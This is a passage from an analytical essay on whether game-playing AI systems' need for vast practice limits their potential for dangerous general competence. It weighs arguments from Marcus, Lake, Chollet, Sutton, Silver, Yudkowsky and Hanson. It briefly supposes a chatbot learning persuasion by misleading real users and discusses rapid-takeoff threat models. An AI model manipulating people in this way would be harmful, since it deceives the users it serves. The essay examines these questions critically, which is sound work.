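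A popular chatbot could collect the hours much faster. If 100 million users each talked to it for ten minutes a day, it would reach 394 million hours in 24 days. But most of those conversations would have no clear score. A user may agree politely and change their mind the next day, so checking whether an argument worked would require asking them again weeks later. The program also couldn't restart a conversation from the same point, because hearing one argument changes how a person responds to the next. And it would be practicing on real people, some of whom it would mislead while it was learning.

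A developer could try to get round this by having a language model play the people. The program could then practise many times and restart any conversation, but it might learn arguments that work only on the model. Swift's team could correct their simulator with 50 seconds of real flight because one drone on one track makes similar errors each time. People differ and may learn to resist an argument they have heard before, so a small sample of real conversations would correct much less.

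Profit is a fairly clear score for business decisions, but it can take years to arrive and depends on many things besides the decision. A company that launches the wrong product can't go back a year and launch another, and its rivals react to whatever it does. Some business decisions are much easier to practise. An online shop, for example, could test thousands of prices and see the results within days.

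In biology, a laboratory experiment shows what actually happens, but cells grow at their own pace and materials cost money. A laboratory running 1,000 experiments at once would need 45 years to accumulate 45,000 years of experiments. Faster computers would not shorten that time unless researchers could simulate the cells accurately enough to replace some of the experiments.

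## Judging what the victories show about data-hungry learners

The victories support a claim about skill in games. People often want a further claim, about what the same methods could do in the wider world, and that one needs an extra premise. The argument about games goes like this:

1. AlphaZero, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar needed hundreds to tens of thousands of times as much practice as a professional player.
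2. Their developers could supply that practice, because computers could run the games in huge numbers.
3. With it, the programs reached or passed the level of top human players.
4. So needing far more practice than a person does not by itself limit how skilled a learner can become.

The third step slightly overstates the results. AlphaStar did not reach the level of the very best players, OpenAI Five beat the champions at a restricted version of Dota 2, and a good amateur can learn a trick that still beats KataGo. But one example is enough to support the conclusion, and AlphaZero's chess is a very good one.

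Dangerous general competence would mean something like doing research, breaking into computers, manipulating people and running long projects at least as well as skilled people do. To get there, the argument needs another premise:

5. The relevant skills can themselves be practised cheaply, or they carry over from skills that can.

The victories don't show that skills learned from millions of games carry over to other tasks. A network trained on chess can't play Go, for example. But the sceptical argument that these systems need too much data to be dangerous is also incomplete, because it holds only if nobody can supply the data and the skills don't carry over.

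The need for data matters most when practice is slow. A laboratory running 1,000 experiments at once would need 45 years to match OpenAI Five's practice, but a learner that needed a thousandth as much practice could finish in 16 days.

### What the games did refute

Few careful critics denied step 4. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University and a leading critic of neural networks, conceded it in advance, writing in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) that with infinite data and computing "there might be little need for any other technique". He objected that real data are always limited.

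The wins overturned some expectations, including OpenAI's own. OpenAI had expected to need new ideas for Dota 2, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into sub-tasks, but it found that it mostly needed scale.

Berner and colleagues also tested how far ahead the program could usefully learn to plan. The measure is the horizon, roughly the stretch of future play whose rewards count in training:

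H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the game time between decisions, 0.133 seconds, and γ is the discount, a number just below 1 that slightly reduces the value of a reward for each decision that comes before it. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. The team took a skilled agent and continued its training with the horizon lengthened to between 6 and 12 minutes. The agent won more games, though the gains shrank towards the end of that range. Twelve minutes is 5,400 decisions, so learning by trial and error can connect an action to a fairly distant result. But twelve minutes is only 1/3,600 of a month, and many of the projects that worry people would take months.

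### Lake and colleagues on building a model of the game

*Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* attributes the practice gap to a difference in how people and machines learn. Brenden Lake and his colleagues think people learn a game by working out what the objects are, what causes what, and what the other players want. Much of this relies on abilities that infants already show, such as expecting objects to persist and people to have goals.

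Someone with a model of a game can use it to pursue different goals. A person who has learned Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend only narrowly, so as not to embarrass them. DQN, the Atari program, would need retraining for each goal. Go players can also adapt to a board shaped like a doughnut or the outline of a city.

People bring years of other experience to a new game, so the comparison can seem unfair. Lake and colleagues say this experience is their point, because machines meant to learn like people should also meet new problems with a great deal of useful knowledge. They doubted that training an ordinary network on many tasks would provide it. In one experiment they cite, a network first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play on each. On a new game, it could then reach scores in one or two million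 frames that had previously taken four or five million. That is still roughly five to nine hours of play, whereas the researchers found informally that people needed only minutes.

Botvinick, Barrett and colleagues at DeepMind answered them in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They agreed that human-like intelligence needs rich internal models, but wanted machines to learn those models themselves. They argued that scientists can write down a good deal of physics for a program, but nobody has a comparable theory of dialogue, Japanese cuisine or ice skating. A designer who builds knowledge into a program draws on a lifetime of experience, so the hand-built program has had a sort of pretraining too. They added that newer methods already needed less data than DQN.

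Events since then support DeepMind's view of where the knowledge can come from. Marcus illustrated human learning with the invented word "schmister", defined as a sister over 10 but under 21. Anyone who hears the definition can say whether they have one. He wrote that deep learning had no mechanism for learning abstractions from a verbal definition, but today's language models handle such definitions easily. They trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so a learner can be extremely data-hungry in its first training and then pick up a new task from a sentence. None of the game programs did anything like this. Language models are therefore much better evidence than AlphaZero that skills can carry over to new tasks.

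The closest example of transfer in these games comes from Dota 2, though it was only to new teammates within the same game. OpenAI Five had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, but it could also play alongside people, which OpenAI had assumed would take dedicated training. Human testers said they felt supported, and one reported that the program's hero had sacrificed itself for hers.

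### Marcus on what the programmers built in

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, asked how much AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had been given before their first game. He writes a mind's abilities as a function of four things:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for built-in algorithms, r for built-in ways of representing a problem, k for built-in knowledge and e for experience. DeepMind said AlphaGo Zero started *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate, which would mean that nearly all of its ability came from e. Marcus pointed out that the programmers had supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They had also chosen convolution, a network design that treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. DeepMind's earlier Atari program had neither the search nor the rules, and he suspected that it would have failed at Go.

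He concluded that AlphaZero's machinery would probably suffice for games with two players, opposed interests, full information, no chance and discrete moves. He expected it to work less well the less a task resembled these games. He also thought that handling both Atari and board games would probably take more built-in machinery than handling either alone.

Marcus seems to have been too pessimistic about how far learning by practice would reach within games. Among later programs, OpenAI Five and AlphaStar handled hidden information without tree search, and MuZero learned both Atari and board games with one method. But he seems to have been right that the programs were never blank slates, because people still built a good deal into them, such as OpenAI Five's hand-made reward and MuZero's tree search.

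How much built-in knowledge matters for the argument depends on who has to supply it. If every new field needs its own experts to write a reward, progress will be slower and people will have more chances to notice it. Marcus's paper doesn't show that every field does, and he says nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many problems.

### Chollet on skill without intelligence

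François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its amount of experience and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. If two systems start with similar knowledge and get similar practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. A developer who can supply unlimited practice can produce high skill in a system that hardly generalises at all. On this view, AlphaZero's strength at chess is less impressive because it took 44 million games to acquire.

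Chollet based the ARC-AGI benchmarks on this definition, using puzzles that people find easy and that are hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that this may tie the idea too closely to one class of puzzle, so that the benchmarks measure skill at those puzzles. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word.

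I would not expect the definition to reassure anyone worried about harm.

A program that breaks into a bank's computers after practising on ten million simulated networks does as much harm as one that learned the same skill quickly. Efficiency matters more when the program meets a new situation it has had no chance to practise, for instance when the bank changes its defences overnight. The ring attack on KataGo and the altered Atari games fit Chollet's account well, since in both cases the programs had practised enormously but could not cope with changes that people handle easily.

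### OpenAI's two statements

OpenAI made two claims about the reach of its methods that seem to conflict. Berner and colleagues hypothesize at the end of their paper that the methods "can solve any zero-sum two-team continuous environment" that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Zero-sum means that one side's gain is the other's loss. In its April 2019 announcement, OpenAI warned that the necessary experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment".

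The statements are compatible because the hypothesis applies only where the warning doesn't. Together they amount to a claim that the methods will work on any contest that people can simulate on a large scale, and may not work elsewhere. The hypothesis also leaves out much that people can simulate, such as negotiations, research and most business dealings, which aren't zero-sum because both sides can gain or both can lose.

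Even within its limits, the hypothesis goes beyond the evidence. StarCraft II fits the description, but AlphaStar learned very little in DeepMind's small-scale test without human data. This doesn't refute the hypothesis, because OpenAI's methods included a hand-made reward and nobody has tested them on StarCraft II at full scale. But it does mean that "these methods" must include a good reward written by people who know the game well. "Solve" is also a strong word for what OpenAI Five did, since it played 17 of 117 heroes and lost 42 games to the public.

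The warning may be slightly too strong. OpenAI said the limitation might not be as bad as it sounds and pointed to its block-turning robot hand, but Swift's drone races are a better example of simulated practice that worked in the physical world.

### Sutton on cheaper computing

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gives a reason to expect that the need for heavy practice will matter less over time. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argues from the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision that general methods win in the long run because computing keeps getting cheaper. Programs that build in researchers' knowledge of a subject do better at first, he writes, but then level off. The two methods that seem to scale without limit are search and learning, and self-play turns computing into learning.

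KataGo's Go-specific changes cut the computation needed for training by a factor of about 2.6. Assuming that the price of computing halves every two years, waiting just under three years would have reduced the price of training by the same factor. By the same rough estimate, KataGo's whole fifty-fold saving over ELF OpenGo was worth about 11 years of waiting. Human ingenuity therefore saved a lot of computation, but most of the saving came from general improvements of the kind Sutton favours.

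However, Sutton's argument covers only practice that consists of computing, which leaves out laboratory experiments and most business decisions.

### Yudkowsky on centuries of Go in three days

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who has long warned that AI could become dangerous quickly, drew a bolder lesson from AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. His essay *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* refers to his argument with the economist Robin Hanson over whether a single AI project could rapidly overtake the rest of the world. In his account, Hanson expected accumulated knowledge and many specialised components to hold any one project back. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this, because it had a simpler design than its predecessors and discarded everything people had learned about Go, yet became stronger.

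Yudkowsky anticipated the objection that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. People had the same closed system, he wrote, and still took centuries to learn the game. In his view, a sceptic must therefore believe that the wider world contains many facts that even a very fast thinker can't learn quickly, and that AI can't quickly absorb what people have already found out. He also wrote that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI", and that he had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

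Comparing three days with several centuries exaggerates the difference in learning. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, while humans have played "millions of games" over thousands of years, according to DeepMind's paper, so the totals may not be far apart. DeepMind showed that running thousands of games at once can fit a civilisation's worth of practice into a few days, which is alarming only for tasks that can be practised this way.

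Language models absorb written human knowledge very fast, which has undermined half of the sceptic's fallback. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in a later comment on Yudkowsky's post that the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 also combined a simple design with a great deal of computing and beat more specialised programs. The other half of the fallback concerns unwritten facts that only experiments can reveal, and Go has no such facts.

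Hanson replied that computing had long produced simple tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists, and that finding one more was little evidence about whether a few such tools would be enough for everything. That seems right about AlphaGo Zero alone, but it is harder to maintain about language models, which do many different jobs.

### Silver and Sutton, and the wait for real results

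David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, now concedes much of the sceptics' point about simulators. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) write that agents trained in simulators did not progress from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended problems with many vaguely defined rewards. In their view, language models can handle a wide range of problems, but a system that learns only from human data can't go far beyond what people know. They want agents that start from human data and then learn continually from their own actions, with rewards based on real-world measurements. A fitness assistant might learn from a user's heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results.

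Their best example so far is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes formal mathematical proofs. It started with about 100,000 proofs by people, then generated about 100 million more with a proof checker. This training made it the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is good evidence that practice on a vast scale works outside games in a field where a computer can check every attempt immediately.

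A tutoring program would learn much more slowly. If a million pupils each sat three exams a year, it would get 3 million results in that time, fewer than the 4.2 million games KataGo played in 19 days. Each result would depend on the pupil's teachers, sleep and family as well as on the tutor. Silver and Sutton suggest combining several signals and letting users' feedback adjust the reward, which would help, but they don't estimate how much experience such an agent would need.

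In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the outside world limits how fast AI applications can improve, because developers have to learn from real use. They add that caution slows this learning where mistakes have serious consequences, as with self-driving cars, for example.

A developer with millions of users can have many copies of a program learn at once, which increases the amount of experience but does not shorten the wait for each result. OpenAI's second Dota 2 run went through about 56,000 versions of the network, each building on the last. If every new version had to wait one day for results from the world, the run would take about 153 years, however many copies were collecting experience. (This unofficial estimate is a worst case, since a program can learn from early signs of success and can start from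 a language model's knowledge.) Silver and Sutton accept a version of this point, noting that drug trials can't finish overnight and suggesting that such delays may act as a "natural brake" on AI that improves itself.

The two pairs therefore disagree more about how much work lies beyond the obstacle than about the obstacle itself. Silver has since founded a company to build an endlessly learning superintelligence that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself, so he evidently expects to get past the obstacle.

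### Evidence that would move each side

Lake and colleagues proposed testing whether a Go program can reach professional level after only 50,000 games, their estimate of how many Lee Sedol has played. KataGo needed about 20 times as many. The program could fairly use knowledge from outside Go, as people do. If it also played sensibly on a doughnut-shaped board after reading a description of it, it would have most of the abilities that they and Marcus found missing.

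Chollet's view would be much weaker if data-hungry systems matched people on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks, with no more practice on each than the people had. The tasks would have to include much more than puzzles to answer the objection that his benchmarks are too narrow.

Narayanan and Kapoor would find it telling if a system became expert at work with slow feedback, such as running a company or designing drugs, after little practice on the job. Racing drones and table tennis robots don't qualify, because they get feedback within seconds.

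Sutton, Silver and Yudkowsky should become less confident if years of heavy spending produced top performance only in fields with an exact simulator or an automatic checker. Researchers could test the other half of premise 5 much sooner by training a language model heavily on mathematics and programming, where practice is easy to generate, and measuring whether it also got better at negotiating or planning experiments, which it had not practised. A clear improvement would support the worry about general competence more than any further victory in a game, and no improvement would be meaningful evidence for the sceptics' view.

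Examples of single large innovations that greatly improve a system's performance would change Hanson's mind, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. The conversation also suggests tracking the automation of American jobs as a possible measure of AI progress.
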